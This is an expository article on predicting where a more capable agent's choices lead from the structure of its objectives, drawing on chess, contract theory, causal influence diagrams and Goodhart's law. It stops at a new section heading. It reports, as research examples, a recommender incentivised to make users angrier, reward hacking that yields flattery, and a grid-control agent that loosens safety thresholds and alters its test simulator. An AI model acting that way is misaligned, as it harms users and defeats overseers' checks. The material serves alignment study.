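# Forecasting what a more capable agent will do from the structure of its objectives

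## What does it mean to forecast an agent that chooses better than you do?

Forecasting an agent from the structure of its objectives means using what it wants and how its situation rewards it to predict where its choices will lead, without first predicting the choices. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. The method matters most when the agent is more capable than the forecaster, because the forecaster then cannot work out each move in advance. A client cannot list the arguments a good barrister will make in court, and a regulator cannot list the trades a bank will make next year, but both have expectations about the results, and some of those expectations are sound. Economists have worked on the problem since the middle of the twentieth century, in game theory, mechanism design and contract theory. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up later, once programs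 could outplay the people who wrote them.

An agent's *objective* is what its choices aim at. The *designer*, whom contract theorists call the "principal", is whoever sets the agent's rules, pay or permissions and tries to foresee the result. The *incentive structure* is the objective together with the rules and causal links that connect the agent's choices to it.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

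In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a lecture from the University at Buffalo. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses Deep Blue as his main example in *Vingean uncertainty*, a 2015 article on Arbital, a reference site on AI. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its every move. But they knew that it searched for continuations that its scoring rule ranked highly, and that the rule ranked wins above losses. Against an ordinary player, they could therefore predict that Deep Blue would win far more confidently than they could predict its next move.

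In an earlier essay, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that this kind of forecast is more than ignorance about the moves plus optimism about the result. His stronger player is Kasparov. A weak player can put probabilities on Kasparov's next move. If 37 moves are legal, giving each a probability of 1/37 is well calibrated but useless, and a little knowledge of chess improves on it. Suppose a computer then picks its moves at random from the weak player's own probabilities. On every turn, the weak player's forecast is the same for the computer's move as for Kasparov's, yet the weak player expects to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov.

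The difference shows when the opponent makes an unexpected move. Suppose Kasparov makes a move that the weak player gave a 2 per cent probability. Kasparov compared it with the alternatives and preferred it, so it is probably better than it looks, and the weak player's chances have just got worse. If the random computer makes the same move, it is probably as bad as it looks, because the computer didn't compare it with the alternatives.

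A reasoner with unlimited computing power could follow every continuation to its end, so its beliefs about the moves would determine its beliefs about the result. A human forecaster cannot do this and has to form a belief about the result separately, from what they know about the player.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. *Vingean uncertainty* is the resulting state of mind, in which the forecaster grows less sure of the agent's actions but more sure of their outcome as the agent improves. Both are named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that authors who tried to imagine a world with superhuman minds "felt an opaque wall across the future". He treated the outcomes as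 hidden along with the actions, so the idea that a forecaster can grow more sure of the outcome corrects him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also doubted Vinge's view. In a comment on Vinge, quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he wrote, "I am not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold".

The condition about perfect play matters because most adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can outplay them at it, and a forecaster can work out which moves a perfect program might make. A reader of the Arbital article also objected, correctly, that a person with paper and enough time could carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand and so predict every move. The principle therefore has to concern forecasts that people make with their own abilities in the time they have, since someone who runs the agent's whole calculation is using the agent's ability.

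Knowing an agent's objective is not enough to be confident about the result. Everyone knew in 1996 that Deep Blue was built to win at chess. Kasparov beat it that year, and the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue*, McDermott (1997) admitted that he was wrong. He had misjudged the gap in ability between the two players.

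A forecast that the stronger player will win also depends on the starting position, even when the gap in ability is large. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, reports playing Stockfish, an engine far above any human, with some of the engine's pieces removed. With a rating of roughly 1100, well below a master's 2200, titotal won nine games out of ten when the engine started without its queen, but only about one in fifty when it lacked just a rook. For decades people took it as obvious that a rook's head start was enough for a master to win, but Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which strong players had that advantage over a superhuman engine. The engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, so even specialists had misjudged how much greater ability can make up for a worse position.

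### More actions, better information, better search

An agent can be more capable than the forecaster because it has actions available that the forecaster doesn't know of, because it has better information, or because it searches better among the actions and facts available to both. In chess, the stronger player's advantage is in search, because both players see the whole board and know every legal move. A local taxi driver may plan no better than the passenger but know the streets. Vinge made a related distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, and a strong kind that would involve more than speed, and he asked whether a thousand years of dog thought would add up to any human insight.

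A chess player who has lost can usually follow the winning line afterwards and see why it worked, but a forecaster who lacks some of the agent's facts may be unable to do even that. Yudkowsky (2015), in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when a forecaster cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind, and so cannot predict sharply what it can and cannot do. His strong version covers strategies that the forecaster would not recognise as good even after seeing them. He gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand piping in river water but could not make sense of a drawing of an air conditioner, because the design depends on physics that nobody then knew.

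Containment depends on how one defines the domain. A novice cannot imagine every move a chess program might make, but knows that it will not knock the board over. Unpredictability is also not a sign of general ability. An agent can surprise people merely because it searches options that they find awkward to consider, even if it does worse than they would overall.

Setting an upper limit on how well a strongly uncontainable agent will succeed is very hard. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of people in the tenth century trying to put an upper limit on twentieth-century technology. Setting a lower limit on the agent's success is easier.

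### The lower bound from known options

Decision theorists write an objective as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each outcome's number by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total, or *expected utility*. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents this as the economists' picture of an agent, which updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and maximises expected utility. Using this picture doesn't require a view about what goes on inside the agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour.

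Let A be the set of plans open to the agent, and A₀ the plans in A that the forecaster knows about. Write u(a) for the utility of plan a by the agent's own objective, and let c be the plan that the agent chooses. If the agent chooses the best plan in A, then u(c) ≥ u(a) for every a in A. Every plan in A₀ is also in A. So

u(c) ≥ the maximum of u(a) over all a in A₀.

The agent does at least as well, by its own objective, as the best option the forecaster knows it has. If its search is imperfect and can miss the best plan by up to e, this lower bound drops by e. The forecaster doesn't need to know what else is in A. Economists have built a theory of pay on the same inequality.

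Suppose a friend is driving a visitor to the airport, an example that Yudkowsky uses in *Belief in Intelligence* for other purposes. The friend wants to get there fast, so utility is minus the drive time in minutes. The visitor knows of two routes, and the friend knows of four.

| Route | Does the visitor know it? | Minutes | Cost to the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Yes | 50 | None |
| Ring road | Yes | 40 | None |
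| Back streets | No | 34 | None |
| Private road through a freight yard | No | 29 | An £80 fine |

The best option the visitor knows of has utility −40, so the visitor can forecast that the journey will take 40 minutes or less without predicting any of the turns. The friend goes through the freight yard, and the forecast is correct.

Better information improves the result in a similar way. Suppose there is also a bridge route that takes 20 minutes when the bridge is open and 64 when it is raised, and the two are equally likely. The bridge route then averages 42 minutes, so a driver who doesn't know the state of the bridge prefers the ring road, which takes 40. A driver limited to those two routes who hears the traffic news takes the bridge when it is open and the ring road when it is not, for an average of 30 minutes. An informed agent can always ignore what it knows, so on average it cannot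 do worse than an uninformed one with the same options. If its information is patchy, it can still do worse in a particular case, since a driver who hears a wrong traffic report may go to a raised bridge.

The bound also rules out some predictions. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent *instrumentally efficient* relative to a forecaster if it always does at least as well by its own preferences as the best strategy the forecaster can think of. In its example, an agent wants only paperclips, and someone predicts that it will follow plan X, which would yield 100 of them. A listener who can see a plan Y that would yield 120 should reject the prediction, unless X is better than it looks or Y is worse.

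Few real agents fully meet that standard. Share prices often rise when a company dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that outsiders had seen a better course for some time. Even chess engines fall short in some positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which one side has extra pieces that can achieve nothing. A beginner can see that the position is a draw, but the engine, rated more than 800 points above the human record, scores it as a win. One reader of the Arbital article objected that most interesting agents are better than people at some things and worse at others, and the reply conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the argument needs. A forecaster therefore has grounds to claim the bound only in domains where the agent has shown that it does not miss what people can see.

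The larger problem with the bound is that it may exclude very little. The back streets and the freight yard both take less than 40 minutes, as would a helicopter or a stolen ambulance. The visitor would much prefer the back streets to the fine, but the friend's objective includes only travel time, and the bound constrains only what the objective includes. A more capable agent may also beat the bound by a wider margin, using plans the forecaster knows nothing about. So the bound can be true and still be almost useless to someone who cares about anything besides the agent's score.

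### What every such forecast assumes

In Yudkowsky's version of the drive, the passenger must know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, and must trust the friend to plan well and know the city. More generally, a forecast from objectives assumes that the forecaster knows the objective, that the agent pursues it well, and that the forecaster understands how pursuing it leads to the outcome.

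The last premise is easy to overlook. Suppose the airline has moved the flight to a second airport, and only the friend has heard. The friend's aim and skill have not changed, but the passenger who predicts an arrival at the first airport is wrong. In chess, everyone agrees which final positions count as wins, so the rules fix the link between aim and outcome. Few other settings have rules that fix it this clearly.

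The agent's own beliefs about these links matter too. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the forecaster knows the agent's utility function and has full records of what each decision does in the old environment, and that the agent always picks what it expects to be best. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Doctors then begin to give patients a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two causal models fit all the earlier records equally well. Under one, the first treatment works for 20 per cent of the new patients and the second for 80 per cent. Under the other, the first works for 80 per cent and the second for 40. The forecaster can't tell from the records which model the system has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

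Sometimes the records are enough to rule out some decisions. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if at least one decision is provably inferior under every model that fits the data, and *strongly predictable* if only one decision remains. Their medical system is neither. It is generally easier to rule out a decision when the new condition was already common in the old data. Ruling out one decision is a modest forecast, but it is useful if that decision is the dangerous one.

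### Several agents at once

So far we have considered a single agent in an environment that does not respond strategically to its choices. A *game* is a situation in which several agents choose and each one's utility depends on what the others do. A *strategy* is a complete plan for playing the game. A *dominant strategy* is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the other agents do, so a forecaster who finds one doesn't need to know what the agent expects the others to do.

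Many games have none. Economists then often look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A forecaster could know the drivers' objectives perfectly and still not know which equilibrium to expect.

The lower bound can also fail in games. Suppose two agents can only cooperate, and each gets a utility of 3. Then both gain the option to defect. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, while two defectors get 1 each. Defecting is now dominant, so both defect and get 1. Although they have more options and choose without error, each gets less than the 3 a forecaster would have set as the minimum based on the known option. The bound holds only if the forecaster treats the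 other agent's behaviour as fixed. Against a defector, for example, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. In other games, extra skill brings no advantage.

A designer usually faces agents whose characteristics are private. An agent's *type* is the preferences, information or abilities that it knows and the designer does not. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns what agents say or do into an outcome. An auction, for example, turns bids into a winner and a price. A painting's value to a bidder is part of that bidder's type. The auctioneer cannot look this value up, and so must choose rules that give an acceptable result for every type a bidder might have.

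*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* points out that game theory and standard probability theory assume reasoners know all the logical consequences of what they believe. This makes them awkward tools for forecasting a cleverer agent. Under that assumption, anyone who knows the rules of chess already knows the best line of play. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant make the same complaint in *Embedded Agency* (2019), noting that anyone who knew an agent would act rationally would also know which policy it would follow. The theory therefore can't represent the gap that the chess example began with, between foreseeing the result and foreseeing the moves.

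*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) reviews one attempt to restore it, in which agents prove general statements about their successors without computing each action. But a theorem of logic implies that such an agent becomes inconsistent if it trusts its successor because it trusts reasoning of its own kind. Reasoning with probabilities avoids this obstacle, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility.

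## What can be read from the way a single objective is built?

In the airport example, the friend took a private road and left the visitor with an £80 fine. Someone who had sketched the situation beforehand could have seen the danger. The choice of route affects both the journey time and the fine, but only the journey time enters the objective, so the friend has no reason to seek or avoid the fine. Computer scientists have developed such sketches into a method for working out what an objective gives an agent reason to influence. Economists have studied what happens to the things an objective leaves out.

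### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. The diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) have three kinds of node. A *decision node* stands for the agent's choice, and a *utility node* stands for a quantity the agent tries to maximise. Every other variable is a *chance node*. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a variable into the decision node means the agent observes that variable before choosing. Arrows cannot form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

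Decision analysts first drew influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict the choices of systems that learn to maximise an objective. The forecaster needs to know which variables affect which, but not by how much. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

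A *policy* is a rule for what the agent chooses given each thing it might observe, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. Everitt and colleagues use these terms to define four concepts and give a test for each that uses only the diagram.

| Concept | What it means for a variable X | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better if it observed X before choosing | Add an arrow from X to the decision. X must then carry news about the utility that the decision affects, beyond what the decision and the other observations reveal |
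| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change in X would change the choice | Delete the arrows from useless observations. A directed path must still run from X to the decision |
| Value of control | The agent could do better if it could set X | After the same deletion, a directed path must run from X to utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | Influencing X is one of the ways in which the agent's choice affects its utility | A directed path must run from the decision, through X, to utility |

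A directed path follows the arrows forwards. "Carries news" means what statisticians call *d-connection*. Information passes along a chain of arrows, and between two effects of a common cause, unless the agent already knows the variable in the middle. Between two causes of a common effect, information passes only once the agent learns about the effect. For example, knowing whether it rained doesn't help you guess whether the sprinkler was on until you see that the lawn is wet. Then, learning that it hasn't rained makes the sprinkler more likely. If every route from X to utility is blocked, an agent can ignore X without loss.

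A forecaster who knows the details can also calculate how much information is worth to an agent. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which an agent earns 1 for calling a coin flip correctly and 0 otherwise. The agent can always earn 1 if it sees the coin but earns only 0.5 on average if it doesn't, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

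An example about university admissions shows how the concepts differ. A program predicts applicants' grades from their school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of those predictions. Everitt and colleagues suppose that race affects which school a student attends, and that the school affects the quality of the student's education, which affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. An optimal program therefore uses the school and can ignore gender. There is a response incentive on race, even though the program never observes it, because a student of another race might have gone to another school and received another prediction. If the university hides the school from the program, that incentive disappears. But race then has value of information, so an optimal program will use race, or something that correlates with it, if anyone later supplies it.

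Only two of the four concepts, response incentives and instrumental control incentives, account for what the agent can do. The first version of this framework, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), had only "observation" and "intervention" incentives, which correspond to the value of information and the value of control. Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected that these overstate what will shape an agent's behaviour. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but this doesn't help predict its play if no move can cause the resignation. A pilot would like to know the altitude even when the altimeter is broken beyond repair. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives exclude such cases.

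### Clicks and opinions

Everitt and colleagues apply the fourth test to a system that recommends posts. The system uses a model of the user's original opinions to choose what to show, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts may change the user's opinions, and both the posts and the changed opinions affect how often the user clicks. The designers want the system to show posts that suit the user's interests, not to make people angrier so that their clicks are easier to predict.

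A directed path runs from the choice of posts, through the user's changed opinions, to clicks, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the changed opinions. The user's original opinions have value of control, meaning the system would gain if it could set them. But no path leads to them from the choice of posts, so the diagram does not allow an instrumental control incentive on them.

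Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed of ten posts matching the user's interests gets 5 clicks and leaves their opinions unchanged. An inflammatory feed would get only 4 clicks if the user kept their original opinions, but it changes those opinions as they read and so gets 7. A system that maximises clicks chooses the inflammatory feed. To test whether it has an incentive to change opinions, we can imagine showing that feed to a user whose opinions stay as the milder feed would have left them. Clicks drop from 7 to 4, so 3 of the 7 clicks depend on changing the user's opinions.

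Everitt and colleagues propose changing the objective so that the system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects utility, so the path through them is gone. With the numbers above, the milder feed now scores 5 and the inflammatory one 4. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that the user wants.

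The redesign works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on before seeing the feed. If engineers train it on people who have already read a series of inflammatory posts, it will learn to score such posts highly, and the path will return. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if it were the only one shown.

Even a perfect redesign removes only the system's reason to change the user's opinions. Suppose a third feed, full of conspiracy theories, would get 6 clicks if the user kept their original opinions. The redesigned system will choose it and may polarise the user as a side effect. The same thing happened with the friend's fine.

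### What the diagram leaves open

Everitt and colleagues prove that their tests are *sound* and *complete*. If a diagram fails the test for an incentive, no set of numbers consistent with the diagram can produce that incentive. If it passes, at least one set of numbers does. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, while a path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible. For example, the user's opinions might affect clicks so little that a feed that changed them would not be worth showing. The test also doesn't show in which direction a system would change people, since it may gain by making them calmer.

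The forecaster must also draw the right diagram. This is easier when a designer has built the agent and chosen its reward, because many of the arrows follow from those choices. It is much harder when the arrows represent how people or markets react. A single missing arrow can make an unsafe design look safe, and an agent that knows more than the forecaster may know of an arrow the forecaster left out. Everitt and colleagues add that diagrams are poorly suited to causal relations that change over time.

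The basic tests cover one decision. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend the value-of-information test to several decisions. They assume the agent can make each later decision well without knowing which policies it followed earlier, which is true if it remembers its past choices and observations.

Forgetful agents are harder to analyse. Carey, Lee and Evans describe one that sees a coin, makes a first choice, forgets the coin, and then has to call the result seeing only that first choice. The first choice has no other effect, but the agent can use it to record how the coin landed and earn 1 instead of 0.5. A forecaster who ignored the first choice as pointless would miss this. A test for such cases exists, but in 2024 nobody knew whether it ruled out everything that can be ruled out from a diagram.

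In a diagram with several agents, each agent has its own decision and utility nodes. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that a single-agent diagram can include an adversary's move only as a chance event, while a multi-agent diagram treats it as a strategic choice. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a sound and complete account of outside interventions in such games. To predict the result, the forecaster still needs an assumption about how the agents respond to one another.

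### Measured and unmeasured work

The things an objective omits often compete with the things it includes for the same time or money. Pursuing the objective then harms what it omits systematically rather than by accident. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and clear writing in order to drill what the tests covered.

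In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides effort among tasks at a private cost, and the designer pays a wage that rises linearly with measured results. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point.

Take a teacher who would happily spend 20 hours a week on tested skills and 20 on untested ones. Let x and y be the hours above or below 20 that the teacher spends on each, and let the cost of departing from this pattern be

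½x² + ½y² + kxy.

The number k measures how far the tasks compete. If k is positive, the tasks are *substitutes*, meaning that an extra hour on one makes an extra hour on the other harder. If k is negative, they are *complements*, and an hour on one makes the other easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same distinction to describe how the qualities of an AI system's output depend on one another. The school now offers a bonus worth 6 for each extra hour on tested skills. The teacher adds hours until the burden of the next one would equal the bonus for it.

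| How the tasks interact | k | Tested hours | Untested hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | −½ | 28 | 24 |
| Independent | 0 | 26 | 20 |
| Partial substitutes | ½ | 28 | 16 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 46 | 0 |

In the last row, the cost depends only on the total number of hours. An hour on untested skills costs as much as an hour on tested ones but earns nothing, so the teacher spends no time on untested skills. Even a bonus of 0.01 would have this effect.

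Holmstrom and Milgrom use the case of perfect substitutes to explain why so many contracts pay a fixed wage. They assume that the designer gets nothing of value if the agent neglects the unmeasured task entirely. Any positive bonus then destroys the value of the job. A negative bonus is no better than a fixed wage, because it discourages the measured task and reduces total effort. With a fixed wage, the teacher doesn't mind how the 40 hours are split and so will split them as the school wishes. This holds even if the agent doesn't mind risk, whereas the usual explanation for weak incentives was that agents dislike risk.

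A bonus may still be worth paying when the tasks are partial substitutes. In the third row, the school gains 8 tested hours and loses 4 untested ones, so it benefits if an untested hour is worth less than two tested hours. If risk is not an issue, the best bonus equals the value of an hour on the measured task minus k times the value of an hour on the unmeasured one. The best bonus is smaller if the agent dislikes risk and the measure is noisy. When the tasks are complements, the second term is added instead of subtracted, so the school should pay a larger bonus than if the tasks were unrelated. Forecasting the effect of a bonus therefore requires knowing how the tasks interact in the agent's costs as well as what the contract rewards.

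Some evidence on pay fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies, which tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure and to use independent agents elsewhere. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. But nobody had assigned these contracts at random, so other explanations are possible.

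*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems. It assumes that the quality of an answer has more dimensions than any evaluation covers, that the system has a fixed budget of effort, and that the system's behaviour follows partly the evaluation and partly the designer's real aims. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation misses. Their *distortion index* divides the weight that the system in effect gives each dimension by the weight the designer gives it. Engineers who can inspect the reward model can estimate the index before release. For example, the index predicts flattery if raters find it hard to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one.

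A system that puts too little effort into what its evaluation leaves out may cause only a small loss. Suppose there are two equally valuable dimensions, the evaluation covers one, and quality on each rises with the square root of effort. A system that gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the designer's aims will put 80 per cent of its effort into the covered dimension, where the designer would prefer 50. The designer loses only about 5 per cent of the possible value. The fixed effort budget also assumes that more effort on one dimension means less on another, which rules out the complementary dimensions that make a bonus work well.

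Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as systems gain tools. If a constant share of pairs of tools interact, and each such pair adds a new dimension on which work can go wrong, the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of dimensions it covers tends to zero. But that share counts all dimensions equally, and an evaluation that covers a tiny share might still cover the few that matter most.

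### What happens to omitted attributes

In Wang and Huang's model, the agent still gives some weight to everything the designer values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent that gives no weight to some of those things. In their model, the world has several attributes, and the designer's utility rises with each one, but every attribute uses up some of a limited shared resource. The agent is given a *proxy*, an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and keeps changing the world to increase this proxy for as long as it can.

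If the world settles under this process, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it slightly and use the resource this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy score, so the world has not yet settled.

In their example, the designer of another recommender cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

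| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer benefits at first, because revenue and engagement are too low and the system raises them. After the midpoint, each further increase does more harm than good, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start. A designer who judged the system by its early results would have expected to end up better off.

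The designer's loss in the table is modest because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited losses. For any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy will take the designer below that level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every such proxy exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good is *compact*. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable.

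The proof extends the swap argument. Compactness guarantees that some acceptable state has the highest proxy score of all the acceptable states. From that state, the agent can trade a little of an omitted attribute for a little more of an included one, which raises the score above that of any acceptable state. An agent that maximizes the score must therefore end up in an unacceptable state.

The theorem fails if trade-offs between attributes never get worse. Suppose the designer's utility is the sum of two attributes, and that sum cannot exceed 10. An agent that cares only about the first attribute can raise it to 1,010 while the second drops to −1,000, and the designer's utility is still 10. The loss is also limited if the omitted attributes cannot fall below a tolerable level. The model leaves out cases where improving one attribute makes another easier to improve, as with the teacher's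 complementary tasks.

A designer can also avoid the loss by requiring the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, since any gain in a suitably built proxy is then a real gain. But the designer would need a way to protect attributes that they may be unable to list.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it covers the attributes where a unit of resource currently does the most good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this yields steady improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how fast the designer reacts. A faster agent may therefore be harmful with the same objective that made a slower one useful. If the agent may be wasteful, the designer's only guarantee against loss is to switch it off at once. The remedy also requires that the designer remain able to change the objective.

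The table also shows why the choice of comparison matters. At the start, the designer's utility is 16, below the best possible value of 20, yet no one has suffered any harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that theorems about misspecified objectives often show only that the result is worse than the best possible. They propose comparing it with *baseline value*, the utility the designer would get if nobody deployed the agent. By that standard, the final utility of 14.1 is detrimental.

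But so is a robot that knocks over a vase. To measure how bad a result is, they add *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences. It is usually far below the baseline, because people have long arranged the world to suit themselves. If it were 0 here, the recommender would have undone about 12 per cent of the value the designer started with.

### When does optimising a proxy do harm?

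A proxy can include everything the designer values and still measure it badly. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people aim at it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this can happen. An AI system can produce three outputs, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent a spurious feature, on which the outputs score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, so their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The system rarely produces the third output before training, so in ordinary use higher reward goes with higher quality. But a system that maximises the reward picks the third output, which is the worst.

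Whether optimising an inaccurate proxy does harm depends on whether its errors favour the options that optimisation selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example of a harmless error, a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks every option correctly, so optimising it does no damage. In general, as optimisation continues, quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

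*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a proxy as the true goal plus an error. It represents stronger optimisation by raising a threshold and considering only options whose proxy score exceeds it. The effect on the true goal depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. The paper calls Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful.

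If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, large errors are so rare that a very high score still indicates a good option. When the two are independent and the goal has three times the variance of the error, about three-quarters of an extreme score comes from the goal. If the error has a *heavy* tail (huge errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare) and the goal does not, an extreme score almost always reflects an extreme error, so selecting the top scorers does no better than choosing at random.

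These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. The conclusion still holds if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. The goal keeps rising, although the proxy becomes less and less useful for telling the top options apart. This case is called *benign*.

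They then construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, as they would if the students who knew least cheated most. Stronger selection then drives the value of the goal to its minimum. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts the goal's expected value to about a quarter. A lighter tail makes the decline faster here, so a forecaster can't judge the danger from the tail alone.

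Large errors in a proxy are rare in ordinary data, so a forecaster may not have seen any before a more capable agent finds them. This makes it hard to forecast the agent's behavior from its objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that a trained AI system doesn't exactly satisfy even the objective its designers gave it in training, so there is a second gap besides the one between the proxy and the goal.

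Earlier in 2026, Marklund and colleagues asked in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its proxy objective safe. They consider objectives that reward only outcomes, however the agent brings them about. In one example, an agent runs the software for an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator that was meant to test its code. The danger comes from the agent's skill, since an incompetent agent could do neither of these things.

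Put every outcome's value on a scale where 1 is the best. Let v be the lowest average value the designer regards as safe. Let q be roughly the value that results when a capable agent pursues an arbitrary objective, and let p be the greatest chance that such an agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe proxy must contain at least

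(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. The part in square brackets reflects how much it takes to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because any given safe outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs a long list of alternatives.

Whether this bound is large depends on v, q and p. With v at 0.5, q at 0.01 and p at one in a million, it is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they treat an outcome as a complete record of the future, which might take terabytes to specify, and suppose that the list would need millions or billions of these records. In the formula, this means q must be astronomically small.

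The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version in which similar outcomes share a value. But even in that version, the agent can't use what it learns about one group of outcomes to judge another, and real preferences have far more pattern. The theorem is therefore better evidence that capable optimisation can go wrong when values lack such pattern than that it will go wrong in our world.

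They also prove a more hopeful result, called *Goldilocks' law*. Suppose the designer penalises the agent for departing from simple, harmless behaviour, and some harmless policies that seem equally good would turn out better than others. Then, given even a tiny amount of information about the designer's wishes, some proxy optimised at some strength does better than having no useful agent at all. The theorem shows that such a strength exists, but not how to find it.

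## Do agents with most goals want the same means?

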